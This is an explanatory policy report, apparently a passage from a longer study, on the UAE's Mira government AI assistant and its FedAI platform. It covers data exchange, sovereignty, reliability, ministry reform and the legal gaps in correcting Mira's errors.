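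There is little evidence on whether people in the UAE would prefer Mira to an app or portal. U-Ask's own team admitted that its users tended to prefer a Google search, but people might feel differently about an assistant that completes the transaction for them. The government has not published results showing whether people complete transactions faster or with fewer mistakes through Mira.

Visitors' feedback from the Mira Lab can't show that Mira is better than an app unless people try both. A fair test would give similar groups the same tasks, some with Mira and some with forms, and measure how many people finished, how long they took and how many applications contained mistakes. The results should include people who gave up. Al Marri told Al Bayan that the government should judge Mira by the time it saves, how easy it is to use and how much people trust it, as well as by the number of transactions.

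If the test compared Mira with ICP's current form, Mira might do better only because it had fetched the applicant's records. To find out what the conversation adds, the government would have to compare Mira with a form prefilled with the same records.

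## What shared technology does the model depend on?

Whether people apply through a conversation or a prefilled form, the government needs a way to fetch their records from the entities that hold them and send back an application those entities will accept. Mira can't do this alone, because the ministries keep the records and the power to decide on applications.

### What one assistant needs behind it

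A father might ask Mira whether his family qualifies for the inflation allowance, which the Ministry of Community Empowerment showed at the Mira Lab. Officials have not published a technical design, so the steps here are inferred from how such systems usually work.

Mira would need a machine-readable catalogue of services. The existing catalogue on u.ae consists of pages written for people. The ministry would have to list the income limit, the required records and the emirates covered as separate items. A language model could try to extract them from the web page, but it might misread a condition or use an old version of the page.

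Mira also needs a standard application programming interface (API) to communicate with the ministry's software. An API is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, such as "open an application" or "give me its status". If every entity designed its own, Mira's developers would have to write and maintain a different connection for each. Sharing technology saves more work when entities also need to connect to each other. Linking all 27 entities at the lab directly to one another would take 351 connections, whereas a shared exchange would need 27.

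UAE Pass can establish who the father is, but the ministry must also know that he has allowed Mira to apply for him and what it may apply for. Identity systems usually handle this with a temporary digital permit that covers one task and then expires. His permission wouldn't necessarily cover his wife's salary, even if the ministry counts it towards household income.

Services with a fee carry the added risk of charging a citizen twice. If the connection drops just after a bank has taken the money for a passport, Mira has to check whether ICP received the application before trying again. Developers normally give each request a unique number so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat.

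Finally, the government needs a log of every action: what the father asked, which records Mira read, what it sent and what the ministry answered. If Mira wrongly tells him that his family doesn't qualify, the cause could be a misunderstood question, an old salary record or a mistake in the ministry's rules. Staff could use the log to find out which. Mira and the ministry would need to use the same case number, or staff would have to match their logs by hand.

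### How entities could exchange data

The government could copy everyone's records into one large database for Mira, or leave them where they are and let Mira request what it needs. A central copy is quick to search, but it goes out of date, and a thief could steal everyone's records from one place. Requesting records gives the ministry current information and lets it ask for less, since it might only need to know that the family's income is below the limit, not the exact salary. But the application stalls if the entity holding the record is offline.

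Officials do not appear to have said which design Mira will use. A design based on requests looks more likely, because ICP and other entities already exchange a lot of data through digital links that Mira's developers can build on. But a link built to confirm a visa for a bank may not carry the data another ministry needs for an allowance.

The entities also have to agree on what the data means. One might use "salary" for basic pay and another for total pay, so Mira could retrieve the number correctly and still give the family the wrong answer. The Emirates ID number at least makes it easier to match records about the same person.

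### What FedAI is

FedAI is meant to provide the shared technology for AI agents. The official descriptions cover AI models, development tools and suppliers, but do not mention payments or a system for exchanging people's records, both of which Mira also needs.

The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which Sheikh Mansour chairs, discussed the plan for FedAI on 9 September 2026, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). The council also discussed the first phase of the wider programme, in which officials had surveyed government services, operations and tasks and set priorities. Ministries had submitted projects for the next phase, and the government planned a "customer experience lab" for applying agentic AI to services. The Mira Lab may be the result.

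Al Bayan reported that on 13 October the council discussed a plan to launch AI assistants in phases and the results of linking ministries and federal entities to FedAI. The council also reviewed projects in legislation and government strategy, so entities will evidently use agentic AI for more than public services. The newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that Sheikh Mansour wrote afterwards that the future of governments depends on turning technology into lasting value rather than on owning it.

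The October meeting was six weeks before the Cabinet approved FedAI's launch, so some connection work had begun by then. But published reports do not show how many entities had connected, or whether they were running agents or had only opened accounts.

It is also unclear who runs FedAI from day to day. Al Bayan attributed the launch to the "AI and data track" of the government's agentic AI project, which is part of the programme and not a separate authority. Nobody seems to have named the organisation that would repair FedAI if it failed. Officials have not named a data centre either, but they have described a "sovereign environment" and secure government infrastructure.

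Official accounts also differ on what FedAI's National AI Gateway does. WAM's account of the Cabinet meeting, published by Gulf News, describes it as a single secure point of access. Al Bayan describes what sounds more like a catalogue, where entities look up approved suppliers, available products, examples of use and the requirements for connecting systems.

FedAI's gateway may be more than a catalogue. An AI gateway usually sits between programs and language models, checking each request, sending it to a suitable model and recording what happened. If FedAI's gateway works like this, every agent may depend on it continuously. If it is only a catalogue, a ministry's agents would keep working even if the ministry lost access for a day.

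The benefits for ministries are clearer. They could share software, buy it more efficiently and avoid building the same thing twice. For example, an agent that reads school certificates for the Ministry of Education might also be useful to the Ministry of Higher Education. Al Bayan also described FedAI as a controlled alternative to the AI tools that staff find online. This could be one of its most useful functions, since staff might otherwise paste citizens' files into public chatbots.

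### Does Mira run on FedAI?

None of the main official announcements makes clear whether Mira depends on FedAI. The Cabinet dealt with both at the same meeting, but WAM described them separately. Al Bayan's long report on FedAI's partners did not mention Mira.

The clearest link between Mira and FedAI appears in CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026), which reported that FedAI was "expected to support Mira". The article is weak evidence for this link because it did not say who expected this or what "support" meant, and it described the full list of partners as unpublished, two days after Al Bayan had published it.

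Mira could run entirely on FedAI, or it could run elsewhere and pass work to ministries' agents on FedAI. For example, ICP might build a passport agent there that receives requests from Mira and deals with ICP's own systems. Mira could also call ordinary ministry software directly, without a second agent, which should be enough for a simple task like paying a traffic fine.

Mira seems likely to use FedAI to some extent, since it would be odd for the government to build a national platform for AI agents and then keep its best-known agent off it. But the Cabinet told entities to connect their services to Mira, which they could do without building anything on FedAI. A ministry that has joined FedAI is therefore not necessarily ready for Mira.

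The choice also affects who can fix a mistake. If Mira passes a request to ICP's agent, either one could misinterpret it, and two teams would have to work out which one did. If Mira calls ordinary software directly, only Mira interprets the request.

### The first 17 partners

On 27 November 2026 Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the crown prince of Dubai and a deputy prime minister, attended the announcement of FedAI's first 17 partners. In a post in Arabic, he said the aim was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the partners are meant to give government entities access to advanced technologies, models, platforms and solutions.

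Al Bayan named all 17 companies but did not report what each one does for FedAI. The middle column of the table gives each company's general business, which is only a clue to its role there.

| Partner | General business | Announced contribution to FedAI |
|---|---|---|
| G42, Core42, Presight, Inception42 | AI, cloud computing and data analysis; G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group | Not specified |
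| Etisalat (e&), du | Telecommunications in the UAE | Not specified |
| Moro Hub | Data centres and cloud services in Dubai | Not specified |
| Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle | Cloud computing, from the United States | Not specified |
| IBM | Business software and computing, from the United States | Not specified |
| Cohere | Language models, from Canada | Not specified |
| SAAL, Open Innovation | AI software in the UAE | Not specified |
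| Arabic.AI | Arabic language models, from the UAE | Arabic-language and "sovereign" AI |
| EDC | Al Bayan gave only the initials | Not specified |

Arabic.AI described its role in its own press release, which Wamda published as *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). The company makes its own language models and said it would support entities that need AI for their language, data and infrastructure. It did not name a product, ministry or contract value, and did not mention Mira.

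The government called the 17 partner companies a first group, so others may join. Being a partner may only mean that ministries can buy from the company through FedAI. It doesn't show that any ministry has done so.

On the same day, nine technology companies joined a separate programme to train government staff (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). They are not nine additional suppliers to FedAI.

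Officials have not disclosed which language models Mira uses. The partner list is not enough to identify them, because the large cloud companies sell access to other developers' models as well as their own. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was used in U-Ask, is not on the list, but Mira could still use an OpenAI model through Microsoft. It could also use several models, such as one specialized in Arabic for Arabic speakers and another for people who write in Malayalam.

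### Is the platform sovereign?

The Cabinet approved FedAI as a "sovereign" platform. The announcements do not define the word, which could refer to control over several things:

- Where the data is. Records might stay on computers in the UAE.
- Who operates the system. Government staff, a local company or a foreign supplier might hold the administrator's passwords.
- Who has the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. With a copy of the weights, the government can run the model on its own machines.
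- Which country's law binds the supplier. A foreign government may be able to order a company to disclose data or stop a service, even if the computers are in Abu Dhabi.

The case for calling FedAI sovereign rests mainly on open models, whose developers let others download the weights. Al Bayan reported that FedAI would host such models in a sovereign setting. The government could then keep using a model after a dispute with its developer, and the developer would not see citizens' requests. The UAE also has its own open models, including the Falcon family from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The institute is not one of the 17 partners, but FedAI could still host Falcon.

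Using several suppliers also helps, because a ministry may be able to switch if one raises its prices or leaves. No country of the UAE's size makes all its own chips, cloud software and leading AI models, so almost no government would meet a definition that ruled out foreign technology.

Five of the 17 partners are American. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities with a valid legal order to demand data that a US provider controls, wherever the provider keeps it. Encryption helps if only the UAE has the keys. But a model generally has to process a request unencrypted to answer it, so the data is usually exposed briefly unless special hardware protects it.

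If the assistant uses a closed model, the UAE also depends on the model's developer, which keeps the weights and can change the model, retire it or cut off access. Local hosting would protect the data but would not give the UAE the right to keep using the model. Even an open model needs advanced chips. Most of these chips are American designs, and the US government controls their export.

The four kinds of control can therefore come apart within one platform:

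| | Open model on government computers | Closed American model in a supplier's UAE data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Data location | UAE | UAE, if the contract requires it |
| Operator | The government or a contractor it chooses | The supplier |
| Weights | The government has a copy | The developer keeps them |
| Foreign law | Little hold over a copy already in use, but export rules affect new chips | US law binds the supplier |

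"Sovereign" is a reasonable description of the arrangement in the middle column, but "hosted in the UAE" would be more accurate for the one on the right. FedAI may well include both, and the government has not published how much it will use each.

The Cabinet's 90 per cent target for secure infrastructure covers where the systems run, but not who owns the model weights or which law binds the supplier. It also seems to count systems rather than requests, so the government could meet it by running 90 of 100 agents on its own infrastructure, even if the other ten handled most of the public's requests.

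If a foreign supplier withdrew overnight and Mira could still renew a passport the next morning, the government would have most of the control that matters to the applicant. Officials have not said whether they have tested this.

### One set of safeguards, one point of failure

A shared platform reduces the work of keeping agents safe, because one skilled team can do much of it for all 27 entities. If each entity built its own agents, each would need people who could test them, control access and notice an attack, and a small ministry might have nobody suitable. When the shared team finds a way to trick an agent into revealing someone's records, it can fix the flaw for every entity at once.

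Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose the team installs a new version of a model, and it sometimes confuses the day and month in a date. Many ministries on a shared platform could reject valid applications at once, whereas with separate systems only one might do so for a morning. The error might be hard to spot because the platform would still appear to be working. The team could reduce the risk by testing each update with one entity before releasing it to the rest.

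A full outage would be more obvious. According to Al Bayan, Sheikh Mohammed promised services 24 hours a day, which is a high standard for services that depend on several systems. A passport renewal, for example, might need Mira, UAE Pass, the AI gateway, a payment system and ICP's own software. If each worked 99.5 per cent of the time, each would be down for less than four hours in a 30-day month. But if their failures were unrelated, all five would work at the same time only about 97.5 per cent of the time, and people would be unable to finish a renewal for roughly 18 hours a month. These numbers are illustrative, since the government has published no reliability target for Mira.

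The effect of a failure also depends on where it occurs. People can still pay traffic fines through Mira if ICP's software fails, but if Mira fails they lose every service on it, though they could still use a ministry's app. A failure of UAE Pass would block most of those apps as well, so the government already has one system on which nearly everything depends. Mira is a second such system, and FedAI may become a third.

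An attacker would have the same reason to target the shared parts. The Cabinet's zero-trust policy should help, because it would apply to Mira's requests too. It would help less if the attacker took over the system that issues permissions, since false requests would then look genuine.

The simplest protection against an outage is to keep another way to reach the services. If the government took the word "exclusive" in Aletihad's headline literally and closed the ministries' apps, people would have only the service centres during an outage, and nothing at night. Someone who had to renew a residence permit that day could be fined for renewing late. Officials do not appear to have said whether they would waive fines when Mira is down.

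A second language model would be another useful backup, and FedAI's range of suppliers should make one easier to find. But two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so a backup the team had never tested on passport renewals could make mistakes when handling them during an outage.

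## What must ministries change?

Reliable shared technology would let Mira connect to a ministry's systems, but it would not fix the ministry's procedures. Ministries have to fix those themselves, and officials have spent most of 2026 giving them rules, teams and deadlines for doing so.

### Why connecting an old procedure is not enough

In an imaginary case, a food manufacturer in Ajman imports a packing machine and wants an exemption from customs duty. It must submit a form with a copy of its factory licence, which the same ministry issued. One set of instructions requires the licence to have three months left, while another allows any valid licence. An official then decides whether the machine is "necessary for production".

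Even if Mira filled in that form in seconds, the manufacturer might still wait a week. Mira could attach the copy of the licence, but someone at the ministry would have to open it and check it against the ministry's own record. If the licence had two months left, Mira would have to guess which instruction applied. The application would also sit in the official's queue, however quickly it arrived.

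To fix this, the ministry could stop asking for the copy and choose one rule on expiry dates. If a law sets the rule it wants to drop, it would need someone with the power to change that law. It could also list the machines that always qualify, let software approve those, and send the rest to the official.

A modern language model handles vague rules much better than older software did. But if a ministry leaves the rules vague and lets the model interpret them, two factories could apply for the same machine and get different answers, and neither could find out why. Exact rules can also cause problems, because a strict list would turn away a family whose circumstances nobody foresaw, whereas an official could help them. For decisions like that, the ministry needs to write down when a person takes over from the software.

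Officials seem to have considered the condition of existing procedures. Zawya reported that participants at a workshop in June 2026 discussed judging a service's readiness by how clear and well documented its procedure was, whether its data was up to date and how much of the service was already automated. They also considered how many people used it. This is a sensible way to choose the first services, but it leaves the worst-documented ones until last, close to the deadline at the end of 2027.

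### Who directs the work

The Cabinet, which Sheikh Mohammed chairs, approves the rules and targets. Sheikh Mansour oversees the programme and chairs the council that supervises it. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council reviews the policies, legislation and strategies that federal entities submit, and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

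Al Gergawi runs the programme, though his title has changed. He chaired a "task force" in April and an "executive committee" by June. In November he chaired the National Committee for Agentic AI, which the government had formed in June. These are probably the same group or its successors, though the government does not seem to have said so explicitly.

Below Al Gergawi, officials have divided the work into tracks. Zawya named the heads of two, and Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making* named the head of another.

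| Body | Led by | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Sheikh Mohammed | Approves rules, targets and lists of services |
| Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development | Sheikh Mansour | Supervises AI projects and advises the Cabinet |
| National Committee for Agentic AI | Al Gergawi | Runs the programme |
| Services track | Bin Taliah | Helps entities choose and redesign public services |
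| Operations and institutional support track | Al Hammadi | Covers internal work such as hiring, purchasing and audit |
| Strategic work track | Huda Al Hashemi, an assistant minister | Develops AI-supported ways of making strategy |
| Team in each entity | The minister or head of the entity | Makes the changes |

This arrangement should help when two ministries disagree. If one rejects another's digital record and insists on a stamped copy, the council can take the matter to the Cabinet, which can give an order. Digital agencies in many countries can only persuade ministries. But nobody has published a procedure for settling such disputes, and ministers have many other demands on their time.

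The UAE may also have unified AI, data and cybersecurity under a new Cabinet-level authority, according to a headline alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. It is unclear how the authority would divide the work with Al Gergawi's committee.

### How will the government judge ministers?

The government will assess ministers and entities on criteria that Sheikh Mohammed set in April. These include speed of adoption, understanding of the "new technological reality" and mastery of AI tools, according to the Dubai Media Office. In November Al Gergawi added that each entity's readiness and performance would be assessed periodically.

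The entities will also write some of the measures themselves. Under a framework the Cabinet adopted in May, each entity's minister or head leads a team that sets targets and indicators for the entity's own transformation. There is a case for this, since a passport office and a pension fund need different measures, but a struggling ministry could choose targets it is sure to meet.

Rewarding speed can favour ministries that do less to help people. If one ministry connects 40 services by having Mira fill in the existing forms, while another spends the same months merging ten services into one, the first looks faster, though the second may have saved people more trouble. On the day of Mira's launch, Sheikh Mansour wrote that the success of government work is measured by the difference it makes in people's lives, Al Bayan reported. That standard would favour the second ministry, but the April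 criteria do not include it.

The government launched an AI Readiness Indicator in November 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office, and could use it to compare entities. Officials do not appear to have said whether it counts towards the assessments, how much weight each criterion carries, or what happens to a minister who scores badly.

### April 2026: one set of rules

The Zero Bureaucracy programme began at least two years before the Cabinet started planning for AI agents. It directed ministries to eliminate at least 2,000 unnecessary procedures, cut processing times by at least half and remove all redundant requirements within a year, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Zero Bureaucracy*.

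Ministries reported large gains. According to the UAE Government, the labour ministry cut the steps in its "Work Bundle" by 72 per cent, the completion time by 83 per cent and the required documents by 79 per cent in 2024. In the programme's second phase, in 2025, the Ministry of Community Empowerment removed 292 steps and saved 376 working days of processing time. It held 53 meetings with 2,124 participants and acted on 37 per cent of their proposals, according to *The Ministry of Community Empowerment Records Positive Results in Phase 2*.

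The ministries calculated these figures themselves, and the 376 days are probably a total of reductions across many services. The gains still came before Mira, which shows how much a ministry can do without it. Ministries were still finding redundant requirements in the second phase, so one year was not enough to remove them all.

In April 2026 the Cabinet turned the campaign into standing rules by adopting the UAE Code for Government Services and Zero Bureaucracy. The Code replaces the entities' separate approaches with one federal model for designing services and simplifying procedures. The Cabinet approved three other measures at the same meeting:

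- A digital records policy makes digital records the official source of core data. If the record shows that a licence is valid, a ministry should have no reason to ask for a certified copy.
- A data-sharing policy tells entities to collect data once and reuse it securely.
- A guide for digital projects encourages entities to reuse what exists, such as the national digital identity, and to run pilots and feasibility studies first.

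For the manufacturer in Ajman, the first two measures would remove the need for a copy of the licence. They would not settle which rule on expiry dates applies or whether the packing machine is necessary for production, because only the people responsible for the exemption can decide those questions.

"Collect once" is also harder to put into practice than to adopt. A ministry that stops asking people for a document has to trust another entity's record, and takes the blame if that record is wrong. Officials who have had problems with bad data will want to keep asking for the document. Official accounts of the Code do not mention a penalty for ministries that keep asking.

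### May to August: teams and service bundles

The May framework defined what each ministry and federal entity must do and required each to form a team. Each team includes the entity's leaders for services, operations, digital transformation and AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. This mix matters because the people who understand a procedure often work in a different department from those who run the software. An IT department can connect a form to Mira, but it usually has no authority to shorten it.

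At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved the first services to move to agentic AI, with bundles for citizens, residents, businesses and investors. It does not seem to have published the list. Each bundle requires more coordination between ministries than its separate services did. Someone who starts a business may need one entity's approval before applying to another, so the entities have to agree on the order, which of them collects each piece of information, and what happens to the rest of the bundle if one refuses.

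In June the government gave every entity a small version of this task. More than 300 people from 50 federal entities attended the workshop that Zawya covered, and each entity had to choose one service or operation and launch it with agentic AI within 90 days. They were to choose the service, design how it should work, and then set out requirements and "initial execution plans", so the last phase stopped short of the required launch. Officials do not appear to have published what the 50 entities had running when the 90 days ended.

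In August Al Gergawi's committee issued a common guide to designing services with agentic AI, Al Bayan reported. It is meant to standardise how entities develop services that identify what a person needs and complete the request for them. The entities had already started their 90-day projects by then, so some may have had to redo part of the design.

### Training 80,000 employees

The Cabinet also approved the training programme in May. It covers everyone from ministers to new recruits, in five groups: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce, and people who will train others. Universities and technology companies helped develop it. A digital platform will adapt the courses to each employee's job and current ability.

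Most of these employees will never redesign a service, but many will work alongside AI agents. A person who checks applications needs to know how an agent can go wrong, for example by reporting a blurred date as if it were clear. Leaders need to know enough to question a supplier's promises.

Ministries will depend much more on a smaller group of people who can break a procedure into steps and write it down exactly. These people must know the law and what staff do in practice, including the exceptions that aren't in any manual. A course on AI tools won't teach this. The government has not said how many of the 80,000 are in each group, so it is hard to say how many people will learn this work.

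### November: executive teams and the readiness workshop

The executive teams that Sheikh Mohammed ordered on 25 November may be new, or may be the teams from May under more pressure. Within days, Al Gergawi met leaders and service teams from the federal entities at Expo City Dubai to review their readiness. He told them to speed up and start preparing their services "immediately", according to Emarat Al Youm's *Speeding up government entities' readiness to offer their services through Mira in March 2027* (2026, in Arabic).

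That instruction suggests that some entities had not started. From 30 November they had three to four months until the March launch, not much longer than the 90 days each had received in June for a single service. An entity with a clear procedure and good records could probably meet the date, but one that still had to get a law changed would probably have to miss it or connect the old procedure.

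Al Gergawi told the teams that they shared responsibility for success and would need to integrate their efforts, systems and data. He also gave the end of 2027 as the date for all services and tied the periodic assessments to it. Ministers therefore have reason to treat that date as a deadline, even though officials first presented it as an aim.

### The industry ministry's five minutes

Officials and newspapers have cited the Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology (MoIAT) more than any other ministry as proof that the approach works. The ministry's account, which Al Bayan published on 30 November, covers a package of 15 services for industrial investors, including industrial permits, customs exemptions, halal certificates and the industrial register.

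The ministry reported that some transactions were now instant, in addition to the cut from five days to five minutes and the 14,600 staff hours saved each year. Investors now fill in no fields, down from 275, and preparing an application for a customs exemption takes one minute instead of 15.

The ministry started improving its services long before AI got the credit in headlines such as Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*. In 2021 it began holding meetings with manufacturers around the country, and it then redesigned procedures and cut requirements. By June 2024 it had a team devoted to Zero Bureaucracy, according to MoIAT (2024). According to the UAE Government, the ministry said when it relaunched its website that linked services already let it ask customers for information only once.

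In June 2026, five months before the announcement, the ministry was still simplifying its procedures, and most of its use of AI was yet to come. At an event that month, its undersecretary, Hasan Al Nowais, credited recent progress to simpler procedures, better digital links and work on the investor's journey, as MoIAT (2026) reported. At the same event, the ministry presented agentic AI as a direction it was taking, and investors discussed which unnecessary requirements it should still remove, according to Al Bayan. The ministry promised to turn their comments into a 100-day plan.

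The ministry has not separated the two effects. The table gives a rough idea of what could have produced each gain.

| Reported gain | What simpler rules and linked records could do | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Five days to five minutes | Remove approvals and let ordinary software apply clear rules | Read documents or sort unusual cases |
| 275 fields to zero | Drop questions and fill in the rest from records | Take the remaining details from a conversation |
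| 15 minutes to one for an exemption application | Prefill the application | Find the right exemption from a description |
| 14,600 staff hours a year | Remove checks and repeated data entry | Answer questions and prepare files |

The first gain probably comes mainly from procedure. An application that takes five days usually spends most of that time in a queue, while an official might need 20 minutes to deal with it. To finish in five minutes, the ministry has to let software decide or have an official ready to decide immediately. If the rules are clear enough for software, an ordinary program can apply them without a language model.

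AI may deserve more credit for cutting the 275 fields to zero. Records can supply a company's name and licence number, but not its plans for a new production line. An investor who describes those plans aloud fills in "zero fields" but still has to provide the information.

The starting point is uncertain too. The "five days" may come from the ministry's page *Issue an Industrial Production License*, which lists a service time of five working days. A listed time is a promise to customers and may be longer than the usual wait. The 14,600 hours equal exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, weekends included. That may be a coincidence, but it looks more like an estimate than a count from time sheets.

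Before offering its assistant more widely, the ministry had twelve of the country's largest factories try it in their normal work, and their comments led to improvements, according to Rasheed (2026), in *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI*. The assistant takes spoken and written requests, including in Emirati dialect, for which the ministry used a language guide of more than 120 pages. But large factories have staff whose job is to handle permits. A family workshop that applies once every few years would be a harder test, and may need the help most.

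Reports disagree about whether any of this is on Mira yet. Rasheed wrote that 19 of the ministry's services "are also accessible" through it, but Al Bayan gave March 2027 as the date. Al Bayan must be right about public access, since Mira is not open to the public. The 19 services include the 15 in the package. The ministry showed a bundle of 13 at the Mira Lab, and nobody seems to have explained the smaller number.

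It seems likely that simpler procedures and linked records account for most of the time saved, and that AI made the redesigned transactions easier to use. The ministry could show whether this is right by publishing how long those transactions took after the redesign but before it added the assistant.

### Does a common front end make ministries reorganise?

All 15 services in the package appear to belong to the industry ministry, so one minister could order the changes. But Mira is supposed to work across dozens of entities, and projects like this have a discouraging record elsewhere.

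In *Building the Virtual State* (2001), the political scientist Jane Fountain found that American agencies taking up the internet tended to fit new technology into their existing rules and rivalries. One of her cases was the International Trade Data System, a plan from the 1990s to let traders send their import and export data to the government once, instead of separately to many agencies. The agencies agreed much more easily on the idea than on who would control the system. It was still unfinished in 2014, when President Obama ordered them to complete it by the end of 2016.

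In *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (2006), a review of several decades of research, Kenneth Kraemer and John King also found that computers had mostly reinforced the way organisations already worked, because the people in charge decided how to use them. The UAE's portal, u.ae, fits this pattern, since it still sends many users to separate websites.

Hiding the divisions can still be useful. In Britain, a family can report a death through Tell Us Once, a service that notifies the tax, pension, passport and driving licence authorities. Those bodies remain separate, but the family avoids a series of painful phone calls. This works because each authority needs the same simple fact. The service would help much less if one authority accepted a document that another rejected.

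AI agents make it easier for ministries to hide how much information they ask for. To build a decent form for a phone, a ministry had to confront the 275 questions it was asking, and users complained if it didn't cut them. An agent can answer most of those questions from records without anybody noticing. The ministry is then under much less pressure to ask whether it needs the answers, and its staff still have to process them.

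The UAE has an advantage over the American agencies of the 1990s, because its Cabinet has ordered entities to take part from the start and will assess their ministers. The American case suggests that an order from the top can finish a project that voluntary cooperation could not. But a ministry can meet an order to connect by a certain date without reorganising. Mira gives ministries an occasion to reorganise, but if they do, it will probably be because of the Code and pressure from the Cabinet.

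Outsiders can tell whether a ministry has dropped a requirement by checking whether people who apply at a counter still have to meet it. If they do, the old procedure is still in place, even if Mira's users no longer have to do the paperwork.

### Staff, service centres and money

Al Gergawi said in June that AI agents are meant to enhance what people can do, not replace them, according to Gulf News' *New Dh1m award to recognise the three most impactful AI assistants*. Al Marri, of the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, expects the systems to take over more routine work, leaving employees with tasks that need experience, judgement and contact with people, Al Bayan reported. The industry ministry said its staff would use the hours they save to develop services and raise productivity.

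No official appears to have announced job cuts or a target for the number of staff. But the April plan listed lower operating costs among its aims, and salaries are a large part of what most government offices spend. Ministries could save money without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. It is too early to say what they will do.

The work is likely to get harder for those who stay. If Mira handles the simple renewals, staff will spend their days on lost documents, mismatched names and upset applicants. The number of cases they close would then be the wrong measure of their performance. New employees may also find the job harder to learn, because people usually learn to recognise an odd case by handling hundreds of normal ones.

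Service centres will need some of these experienced people, but Emarat Al Youm's detailed account of the November workshop mentions neither the centres nor the ministries' existing apps. Until the government decides what to do with the centres and apps, ministries will have to keep both running while they prepare for Mira, and apply every rule change at the counter, in the app and in the assistant on the same day.

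The government does not seem to have published a budget for Mira, for connecting the services or for the training. The only sum officials have announced is a prize of 1 million dirhams (about 272,000 US dollars) for the three best AI agents developed within the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. The Ministerial Council is responsible for making public spending more efficient, and the April guide on digital projects should discourage ministries from each paying for the same thing.

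Training will also take a lot of staff time. One day for each of the 80,000 employees would take as many hours as the industry ministry would save in about 44 years at its reported rate.

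## What protects users' data, access and right to correction?

Suppose a man in Sharjah asks Mira to renew the residence permit of his wife, whom he sponsors. He mentions that she has a new passport, but Mira fills in the old number from a government record. ICP sends the application back, nobody tells him, and the permit lapses. By the time he finds out, he owes 40 days of fines at 50 dirhams a day, a total of 2,000 dirhams (about 545 US dollars).

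Somebody should have noticed the old number, and somebody now has to correct it and bear the cost. The husband also needs a record of what he told Mira. In October 2026, Al Bayan columnist Nidal Al Tunaiji asked more generally who reviews algorithms' decisions and who is responsible when they are wrong. Three federal laws partly address these questions.

### The data law leaves out the government

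The first is the personal data law, Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021. *Data protection laws*, on the UAE government's portal, describes it as protecting the privacy of individuals in the UAE. If a private company had made the mistake, the couple could use this law to have wrong data corrected without undue delay and to ask for a person to review an automated decision. They could also find out, free of charge, with whom the company shares their data, and complain to a regulator.

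But in the official English text of the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), Article 2 exempts "government data" and government entities that control or process personal data. It also exempts personal data held by the security and judicial authorities, and health and banking data that have their own laws. The couple therefore can't use the law against ICP or, presumably, against whichever federal body runs Mira.

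It is less clear whether the law applies to Mira's suppliers. It covers companies, including government-owned ones, so a cloud provider might have duties under it. But the provider would be handling government data, and the law does not define that term, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

The law has had little effect so far, even on private companies. The Cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months of the law but still had not done so in June 2026. The Data Office, which was meant to hear complaints, had never become fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

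That month Sheikh Mohammed announced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority to take over the Data Office, the federal AI office and TDRA's digital government work. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it. Its functions include setting national priorities for a digital government that uses agentic AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*. The same body will therefore promote systems like Mira and oversee the data they use. It should understand those systems well, but someone with a complaint might prefer a regulator with no stake in the project. The authority's power to enforce anything was still uncertain when the law firm Al Tamimi & Company wrote *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*.

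The law still limits what officials can do with people's records. The constitution protects the secrecy of communications, a 2019 law restricts the disclosure of patients' information, and the cybercrime law punishes unauthorised access to government systems. But these rules mostly forbid misuse, and don't give people a general right to see what ICP, the federal identity authority, holds about them and have it corrected.

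### Whose mistake is it?

The second law, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree Law of 2021 on Electronic Transactions and Trust Services* (2021), does apply to government authorities. It covers any system that acts without a person's involvement at the time, though its drafters were probably thinking of simpler software. It also makes contracts between such systems valid, but a permit renewal is not a contract, so the law's rules on who sent a document matter more here.

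Under Article 12, a document counts as a person's own if an automated system sent it on that person's behalf. The government programmed Mira, but Mira sent the renewal application for the husband. The law's definition of a sender also excludes anyone who only provides the service of processing or sending. ICP could therefore argue that the application, including the old passport number, was his.

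An exception covers errors that the recipient knew or should have known about, but only if a technical failure caused them during transmission. That fits a garbled file better than this case, because the application reached ICP exactly as Mira wrote it. The husband could reply that government software copied the number from a government record after he had said it was out of date. That seems a strong argument, but it is hard to predict how a court would treat it.

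The rules on timing could also hurt him. A message counts as received once it enters the system the recipient has designated for the purpose. If using Mira means designating it to receive his messages, he legally received ICP's request for a correction when it reached Mira, even if Mira never alerted him.

The same rule also helps him show that he applied before the permit ran out, because his application counts as received when it entered ICP's system. But an acknowledgement of receipt, such as a message from Mira saying "ICP has your application", proves only that the document arrived, not that ICP agreed with its contents.

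### What would prove what he said?

The same law lets courts accept electronic records as evidence, but that helps the husband only if the record exists and he can get a copy. The law describes how to store records that other legislation requires people to keep, but it doesn't require the government to save conversations with an assistant or hand them over. In a dispute with ICP, the government would hold most of the evidence.

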